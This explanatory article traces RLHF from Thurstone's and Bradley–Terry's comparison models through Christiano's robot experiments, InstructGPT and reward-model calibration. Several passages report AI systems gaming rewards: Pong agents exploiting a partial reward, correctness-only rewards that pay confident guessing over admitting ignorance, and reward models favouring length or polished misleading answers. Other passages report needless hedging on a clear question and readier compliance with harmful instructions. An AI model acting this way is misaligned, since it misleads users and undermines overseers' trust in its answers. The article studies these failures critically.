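# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from preference learning to calibrated decisions

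## How training on human preferences works in outline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and mark the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any output. Further training then makes the original model more likely to produce outputs that score well. RLHF was the central step in training ChatGPT and the assistants that followed it.

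### From predicting text to earning a reward

Developers first train a language model, a large neural network, only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text from the web. The resulting pre-trained model gives every possible next token a probability, and it can write long passages by drawing one token after another. This training does not require the model to do what a user asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, a pre-trained model from 2020, in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, also in French. The output was a good guess at how a web page of writing exercises might continue, but it was useless as a reply.

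The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People write example prompts with good responses, and the developers train the model further to imitate those responses. This works up to a point, but somebody has to write every example, and imitation gives the model no information about which of its own answers are better.

Reinforcement learning supplies that information. The model acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. In *Training Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives the simple example of a thermostat that at first flips the heater on and off at random and, over many rounds of reward, learns to heat when the room is cold. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. This description fits a language model with little adjustment. The situation is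 the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the reward is usually one number for that response, after which the episode ends.

A thermostat's reward is easy to write down because it depends only on the distance from the target temperature. Many goals are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The formula would have to turn the robot's sensor readings into a measure of how well the scrambling is going, and nobody knows how to write it. A rough formula is arguably worse than none, because the robot may find behaviour that satisfies the formula but leaves the egg raw. Yet a person who watches two short clips can often tell at once which attempt is better. With about an hour of such comparisons, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot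 to do a backflip, which also had no obvious formula.

Having a person give every reward directly is impractical, mainly because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can judge all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a reward function to a modest number of human comparisons and used it to score the behaviour. A helpful reply to an open-ended question is like the backflip, easy to recognise but hard to specify, so the same method applies.

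### InstructGPT, the standard case

Later work copied the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3 in three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network) and named the results InstructGPT.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to provide the human feedback, after a screening test that checked, among other things, whether they flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs much as the researchers did. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, roughly three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most of the pairs,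 so a preference in the training data is usually one contractor's opinion, formed under OpenAI's written instructions.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, each paired with a demonstration of a good response. Labellers wrote the demonstrations and most of the prompts.

Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. On these pairs the researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. They assumed that the difference between two scores determines the odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other (the Bradley–Terry model). They used a reward model of this size even when the policy had 175 billion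 parameters, because training a larger one could be unstable.

**Policy optimisation.** The last step used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. The policy generated a response, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update, shifted the policy towards higher scores. A KL penalty reduced the reward as the policy moved away from the supervised model it had started from. The run covered 256,000 responses, so each prompt came up about eight times. For the largest model, this step took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3.

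The main result is that labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The test prompts came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have favoured it, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3 and found similar results. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

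Still, a model trained to please labellers ought to win a comparison that labellers judge, so the truthfulness results are more informative. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which labellers had preferred to a much larger GPT-3 but which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than the GPT-3 of its own size.

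Some things got worse. Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the loss of ability on standard language benchmarks, and for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt, it looked like this:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning and pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
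| DROP, reasoning over a paragraph (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the version called InstructGPT. To train it, the researchers mixed the reinforcement-learning updates with ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data. This recovered much of the lost performance, though hardly any of it on DROP. The supervised baseline also does badly on DROP, so reinforcement learning is probably not the only cause there. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, strengthening the KL penalty instead did not reverse the losses, even at a hundred times the usual setting.

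InstructGPT was also better at following harmful instructions. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. During training, the labellers had put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but the researchers reversed that order for the final evaluation.

A smaller fault, but one more relevant to what follows, is that InstructGPT sometimes hedged when the answer was clear. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the many factors involved. The cannonball would clearly smash the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the labellers, whom they had told to reward epistemic humility, tended to favour answers that hedge, and that the reward model learned this preference. If so, InstructGPT learned to sound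 uncertain because labellers preferred answers that did.

### RLHF in 2026

The main addition since then is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In an example from Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, the task is to sum the primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests.

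Models built to reason at length before answering get a great deal of RLVR, but according to Lambert they still get large amounts of RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as clarity. Developers usually run the pipeline repeatedly, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. An RLHF stage can also run without new human labels. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, an existing open reward model supplies every score for that stage.

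### Calibration, with a worked example

Calibration is the standard way to measure how well a model handles uncertainty. A forecaster is calibrated if the statements it gives probability *p* turn out true a fraction *p* of the time. For example, if a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

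Suppose a model gives probabilities to 20 statements, and someone later checks which were true.

| Stated probability | Number of statements | Number true | Fraction true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

These invented forecasts are too extreme at both ends. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It sorts the forecasts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts:

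ECE = (10/20 × 0.2) + (5/20 × 0) + (5/20 × 0.2) = 0.15

On average, then, the stated probabilities are 15 percentage points off.

The Brier score uses individual forecasts instead of bins, averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false, and a lower score is better. Each of the seven true statements at 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three false ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so that row totals 2.50. The row at 0.6 totals 1.20 and the row at 0.2 totals 1.40. Dividing the sum, 5.10, by the 20 statements gives a Brier score of 0.255.

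ECE and the Brier score can disagree. Twelve of the 20 statements were true, so a forecaster that knew only this base rate could assign a probability of 0.6 to every statement. Its ECE would be zero, but its forecasts wouldn't help distinguish true statements from false ones. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly better than the model's, because the model's overconfidence worsens its score. If the model kept its three groups but stated probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would fall to 0.225 because it would separate likelier statements from less likely ones. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities are useful.

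A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated either. Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on the same images. The deeper network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the network's probabilities got worse.

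### Three things a reward can pay for

Suppose a user asks what year two countries signed a minor treaty, and the model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. What the model learns to say depends on which responses training rewards.

RLHF rewards a model for human approval, so it reinforces whatever influenced the labellers' choices. Accuracy is one of those influences when a labeller knows the answer or looks it up. Otherwise, labellers may well prefer a fluent answer that gives the wrong year to an honest "I'm not sure". Labellers instructed to value humility may prefer a page of hedging to either.

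If the reward depends only on a check of whether the answer is correct, as in the simplest RLVR, the right year earns 1 and any other response earns 0. A guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know", so the model maximizes its reward by always guessing. Stating a wild guess as certain doesn't reduce the reward.

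A reward for calibrated probability requires the model to output the probability that its answer is right, then scores that probability against the outcome, regardless of whether the user liked the answer. Under the Brier score, a model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average if it outputs 0.6, 0.25 if it outputs 0.5, and 0.40 if it outputs 1. The expected loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules.

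## Learning from comparisons before language models

The formula that turned labellers' rankings into a reward for InstructGPT is much older than language models. Psychologists and statisticians developed it to compare handwriting samples, chess players and food.

When people score items out of ten, one judge's 7 can be another's 5, and the same judge may grow stricter over an afternoon. When a judge compares two items side by side, the same standard applies to both. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, adds a practical reason from taste tests, where people judge flavours and smells more easily a few at a time, before their senses tire. Christiano and colleagues also observed that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though they give no numbers for this. In a related test without people, they trained the reward model on either comparisons or the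 true score of each clip. Comparisons worked much better for simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games.

### Putting judgments on a scale

Comparisons are not perfectly consistent either. A person who sees the same two handwriting samples on different days may pick a different one each time. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used that inconsistency to measure differences in quality. He assumed that every look at a sample leaves an impression of its quality, that these impressions scatter around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The closer two samples are in quality, the more often their impressions come out in the wrong order. The share of judgments that favour one sample therefore shows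 how far apart the two are.

Thurstone's law puts this as

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of their impressions, and r is the correlation between the two impressions in one judgment (a judge in a generous mood may think better of both). x₁₂ is the observed proportion converted to standard deviations on a normal curve (0 for 50%, about 0.61 for 73%). If every pair had its own correlation, there would be more unknowns than observations, so Thurstone made a series of simplifications. The simplest, his Case V, gives every sample the same spread and sets the correlation to zero. The distance between two samples is then 1.41 times x₁₂, so a 73% preference puts them about 0.87 spreads apart. He recommended this version only for rather coarse work.

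The equation contains no physical quantities. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone recalled that when he taught the subject at Chicago, he stopped asking students which of two weights felt heavier and instead asked which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. He couldn't check these answers against physical measurements, so he looked for internal consistency. If the theory is good, one should be able to erase some of the proportions from the table and reconstruct them from the rest.

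RLHF uses a version that is easier to compute. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive number π, its worth, and set

P(A preferred to B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

An item with twice the worth of another should win two comparisons out of three. Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the formula for chess in the 1920s, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, and chess players still use the closely related Elo ratings. Writing each worth as the exponential of a score *s* gives the logistic form:

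P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If two replies have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and a judge should prefer the first reply with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73% of the time. Differences of 2 and 3 give 88% and 95%. Adding 5 to both scores, to get 6.2 and 5.2, leaves the difference and the probability unchanged. The same is true of any constant added to every score, so comparisons can't determine where zero is. A score of 6.2 means only that a reply will probably beat one with a score of 5.2, not that it is good. Similarly, the 73% is the probability that a judge prefers the first reply, not that the reply is true.

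Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. Tasters chose version 2 over version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons. The best-fitting worths for the four versions are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, which imply about 116 wins for version 2 in those 140 comparisons. Nobody had compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but the worths predict that version 3 would win 62% of the time. Such predictions matter for training a model, because people will never have judged most of the pairs of outputs it could produce.

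In practice, Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic curve fit data almost equally well. The psychologist Duncan Luce supplied an argument for the logistic one in 1959. His choice axiom concerns choices from larger sets. If someone picks among A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and C then drops out, the axiom requires A and B to keep their ratio of 5 to 3, so their probabilities become 62.5% and 37.5%. In symbols, where S is a smaller set of options taken from the full set T,

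P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over every k in S)

Hamilton and colleagues show that the axiom holds if and only if each item has a fixed worth and people choose it in proportion to that worth. For two items, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The axiom is less plausible when options resemble each other. If C is nearly a copy of A, most people who chose C will switch to A when C is removed, and the ratio of A choices to B choices will rise.

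### Early uses in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning first used human judgment in the form of ratings. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches an agent (the program that acts) and rates its actions as they happen, and the agent learns to predict the ratings. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that TAMER treats each rating as an estimate of how good the action is in the long run, so the agent can take the action with the highest predicted rating.

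People may not mean this by a rating. COACH, a method from 2017, treats the same signal as a judgment of whether the action was better than the agent's usual behaviour. A trainer who praises a beginner's clumsy attempt, but wouldn't praise the same attempt from an expert, fits COACH's interpretation and not TAMER's. Live rating also takes a lot of the trainer's time. COACH's agent learned only while the trainer was giving feedback, which Christiano and colleagues considered infeasible for Atari games. TAMER's tasks were simple enough to learn fairly quickly.

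In 2011 two groups independently proposed learning from preferences instead. One group, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, had a person compare complete runs of the agent's behaviour. From the answers they fitted a utility, a score for a whole run. The utility was a weighted sum of hand-defined features, and the method learned only the weights. They worked on small problems, such as continuous ones with four degrees of freedom.

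The other group included Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier, who compared two actions in the same situation. Their method tried each action, then followed the current policy and compared the returns. It learned a classifier that predicts which of two actions is better in a given situation, and these predictions can rank all the available actions. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) note in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that a person would find it hard to judge which action is better, because this requires knowing the long-term outcome of a single action.

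Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli (2012) learned a policy directly. They assigned a probability to each candidate policy, drew two candidates, ran both from the same starting point and asked which run was better. Each answer raised the probability of policies that behaved more like the preferred run. They measured similarity by geometric distance, which limited the method to situations that a few numbers can describe. The answers in their experiments came from a simulated judge built on the method's assumptions, so the experiments are weak evidence about real people.

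Of these, the utility suited larger problems best. Learning a policy directly can take very many queries, but a fitted utility can score new behaviour without further queries.

### Christiano and colleagues' experiments

Christiano and colleagues kept the utility but replaced the hand-written features with a neural network. They also made the question much smaller by showing the person two clips, each one to two seconds long. The person answered "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", usually within three to five seconds. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

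The network assigns a reward to every moment in a clip. These rewards add up to a total for the clip, and the two clips' totals replace the scores in the logistic formula. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The formula implies that people almost never choose the worse clip when the totals are very different, but people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which keeps every predicted preference between 5% and 95%.

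Three processes ran at once, and none waited for the others:

- The agent practised, using a policy-gradient algorithm to earn more of the reward that the network currently predicted.
- The person compared clips of the agent's behaviour.
- The network trained on all the answers so far (in the Atari games, on the latest 3,000).

People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience in total.

The researchers trained three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and used the average as the reward. To avoid wasting questions, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed the person those for which the networks' predictions of the person's preference differed most, expecting the answers to be informative. In some tasks, this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

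The first tests used tasks with a known score, which the researchers hid from the agent. On most of the eight simulated-robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons came close to matching agents trained on the true score. With 1,400 comparisons from an automatic judge, which always chose the higher-scoring clip, agents did slightly better than with the true score. This was probably because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually led to a high score later. On one task, with a robot called Ant, agents did better with human comparisons than with the automatic judge's, apparently because people had been instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

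Seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were harder:

| Game | Result, compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 automatic comparisons |
| Seaquest | Came near it with automatic comparisons, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | As Seaquest with automatic comparisons; with human ones, never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot but never caught up with automatic comparisons |
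| Enduro | Did better with human comparisons, because people rewarded progress towards passing a car |

These results call for some caution because each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers judged the comparisons for two of the robot tasks. The contractors' instructions also came close to describing how the tasks were scored. For a robot called Hopper, contractors had to judge movement to the right first and use height as the tiebreaker. So the benchmark tests mainly show that comparisons can convey a goal that somebody has already put into words.

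The backflip is better evidence that the method serves its real purpose, because no score for it existed. The simulated robot learned it from 900 comparisons. Another learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and the car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars, instead of passing them, from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. Human labour was also cheap by then. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

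The method failed when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The comparisons covered only early behaviour, so as the agent improved, it reached situations unlike those that people had judged. In these situations the reward network matched only part of the true score, and the agent kept maximising that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

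### Assumptions behind the scores

The mathematics had changed little since the 1950s and still rested on the assumptions that value lies on one scale, that preferences stay the same while people state them, and that judges are interchangeable. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that such assumptions became blind spots when developers moved the method from control problems, where success is clearly defined, to language, where it often isn't.

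If each item has a single score, the scores cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose most people prefer reply A to B because it is shorter, B to C because it is kinder, and C to A because it is more thorough. No three scores can reproduce these majorities, and if the majorities are equally large, the best fit gives every reply the same score, as it would if people had no preferences. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fitted data on food and consumer products well. When it did not, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have changed what people were judging. Open-ended replies differ in many such ways. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. One reader may care about the rhymes and another about the imagery, but a reward model has to give each poem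 a single score.

Thurstone allowed impressions to fluctuate, but around a fixed centre, so the noise averages out over many judgments. Drift doesn't average out, because the centre itself moves. A labeller might like a certain opening phrase at first and be sick of it after two hundred replies, and a single score can only blend the two tastes. Lambert and colleagues raise this problem, noting that people label many examples in sequence while training treats every label as independent. They add that the way a screen displays the options also influences what people choose.

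Thurstone was careful about treating judges as interchangeable. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he wrote that his law applies ideally to one observer who judges every pair several hundred times. To use it on a group whose members each judge every pair once, he had to assume that their opinions of an item follow a normal curve. He considered this assumption safe unless prejudice split the group, but later rejected it for some foods, such as artichokes and oysters.

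Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper gives a small example of the problem, and Bradley reprints it. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge made 15 comparisons, and each diet could win at most ten of them.

| Diet | Wins, judge 1 | Wins, judge 2 | Wins, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Judge 1 hardly ever chose diet 1, while judge 2 chose it most often. When their choices are pooled, a statistical test shows no clear difference between the diets. A reward model trained on the pooled data would still rank diet 1 last, although it was judge 2's favourite.

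The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors could come from people who share the same preferences but answer a little erratically, or from two groups who firmly disagree about some of the replies. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit treats both cases alike. Economists have long disputed whether it makes sense to combine different people's preferences. Lambert and colleagues point to impossibility theorems, beginning with Kenneth Arrow's in 1950, which show that no method of combining preferences can satisfy every criterion of fairness at once. One way around them is to assume that the strengths of different people's preferences can be compared, and a single reward score for everybody seems to need a similar assumption.

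Lambert and colleagues are more convincing about what could go wrong than about how often it does. They ran no experiments, and much of their paper is open questions, such as whether paid labellers follow their instructions or their own values. InstructGPT's success with new contractors suggests that judges' preferences overlap enough for a shared score to be useful on average. The score could still regularly get a minority's preferences wrong. In 2023 outsiders had little chance of finding out, because developers rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously.

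## The reward model

Bradley fitted a separate worth to each of four products. A language model can write too many replies for that approach, so the reward model computes each score from the text itself. The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer.

### From a choice to a number

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and they continued the conversation from the one they picked. In some conversations they made ordinary requests for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Workers also marked how strong each preference was, and the researchers dropped the weakest ones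 and counted the rest equally. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

A comparison reflects only what the worker noticed. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. Workers often chose replies containing web links that didn't work.

A language model converts the text it reads into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a single row of weights. The model multiplies each number in the list by its weight and adds up the results, usually at the last token, to get one score for the whole reply. In the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the list has 4,096 numbers, so the new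 layer has only 4,096 weights. That layer starts with random weights, and the rest of the network starts as a copy of a model already fine-tuned on the task.

Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the logistic function, so the σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the person made. If the chosen reply scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the lower-scoring reply, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

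For each comparison, the gradient raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the rejected one's by equal amounts, and its size is 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). In the example the size is 0.27, or 0.73 if the person chose the lower-scoring reply. When the chosen reply is already 5 points ahead, it is only 0.007. Training therefore depends mostly on pairs whose scores are close or that the model ranks wrongly.

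This loss is also a proper scoring rule for predictions of human choices. If 70% of labellers would choose one reply over another, the average loss is lowest when the first reply scores 0.85 higher, because σ(0.85) is 0.70. A larger gap would rank the pair just as well but would increase the loss whenever a labeller chose the other reply.

A labeller's ranking of K replies gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs. For example, four replies ranked in the order A, B, C, D give AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. These pairs are not independent, since a labeller who misread A has probably made three of them unreliable. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all of InstructGPT's pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaged their losses, which also required less computing because the network had to process each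 reply only once.

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward scale, so Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores to make human-written summaries average 0. A positive score then meant better than a typical human summary. The shift also keeps reinforcement learning from starting with rewards at an arbitrary level. Doubling the scores, unlike shifting them, would change the predicted preferences, turning a 73% preference into 88%, and would give the reward more weight against the KL penalty.

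### Summaries of Reddit posts

Two years before InstructGPT, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used this method for a single task, summarising Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. More than half of the posts came from a forum about relationships. After passing a paid training stage, the labellers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries. They wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, because ambiguity is harder to notice once you know the story.

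Labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73% of the subset they had labelled most. After the researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of the disagreement about summaries therefore probably came from details that somebody had missed, although some researchers may just have given way during discussion. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still collected only one label for most pairs so that they could cover more pairs. Throwing out the less confident labels made the reward model worse.

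On pairs of summaries from a small supervised model, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched a labeller's choice 71% of the time, while labellers matched each other 69% of the time. A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which labellers agree. If 80% of labellers favoured the same summary in every pair, two of them would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a random labeller 80% of the time. The combined view of several labellers matched another labeller's choice 74% of the time, more than the reward model's 71%. Doubling the training data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8.

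Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model on deliberately altered summaries. When they swapped the people's roles in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It preferred summaries with small human improvements 83% of the time, compared with 84% for other people, but when the improvements made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 63% and 76%. The reward model therefore had a length bias before any reinforcement learning. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, a smaller reward model with 1.3 billion parameters usually gave a higher score to a summary with an irrelevant "What should I do?" at the end.

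People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on these scores to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained the same way was preferred about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. Length also explained about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the supervised models, which were trained to imitate whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to pay for the same thousands of hours of labour to collect high-quality demonstrations.

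### The score difference as a forecast

The difference between a reward model's scores for two replies predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other, so anyone with new comparisons can check the model's calibration. Bai and colleagues grouped unseen pairs by score difference and counted how often workers had chosen the higher-scoring reply. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the frequencies closely followed the logistic curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, as workers chose the higher-scoring reply a little more often than the scores implied.

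These probabilities describe the choices of a particular group of workers. Early in the project, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons. The reward model is also well calibrated only on replies like those in its training data. It picked the workers' favourite less often when both replies had high scores, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such replies. In a separate test with replies written by people, the model gave a high probability to the wrong reply in a few cases, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest "I don't know".

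Newer checks mostly use benchmarks instead of fresh human choices. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) uses RewardBench 2, a test by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) in which one of four replies is right. The paper turns the four scores into probabilities with Luce's rule, which makes each reply's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak enough that a model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

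Reward models can differ greatly in calibration and accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains reward models to give a probability to each of several quality ratings instead of a single score. On *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the best of them had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.2% and an accuracy of 91%, compared with 26.7% and 70% for the baseline.

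*WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE below 3%, but only after Platt scaling, which multiplies the score difference by one constant and adds another before applying the logistic function. The researchers fitted both constants on half of the test data. If the multiplier is 0.5 and the added constant is 0, a difference of 2 means a 73% chance instead of 88%. The low error shows that bigger differences go with more reliable verdicts, but not that the raw scores, which reinforcement learning would normally use, were well calibrated.

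Benchmark labels also change what the probability means. Suppose 60% of people prefer a charming reply with a false date to a dull one with the right date. A reward model calibrated to people's choices should give the charming reply a 60% probability of being preferred, but a benchmark that labels that reply as wrong will count the full 60% as error.

### What the fit does with disagreement

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how a Bradley–Terry fit combines the choices of judges with different tastes. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is or which instructions the judge followed. They proved that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank replies by a voting rule called Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the share of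 judges who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

Suppose that 60% of judges rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

60% of judges prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C, yet B has the highest Borda count. The best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. These scores imply that 58% of judges prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If C had not been in the data, A would have scored higher than B. The ranking of two good replies can therefore depend on which bad replies the developers included.

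B is a defensible winner, since everybody ranks it first or second. The result is harder to defend when a few people care a great deal. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions, and most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. To use invented numbers, if the chatbot mentions the grants, each of the 80% who are well off loses 1 point and each of the others gains 10. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the choices go against mentioning the grants, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. A comparison doesn't record how much someone cares, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The problem goes away if hidden context acts as the same random noise on every reply, which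 was roughly Thurstone's assumption.

Borda counts also reward tactical voting. If the 60% in the table pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would drop to 40% and A would win. Paid labellers have little reason to exploit this theoretical weakness, but users whose votes train a product might.

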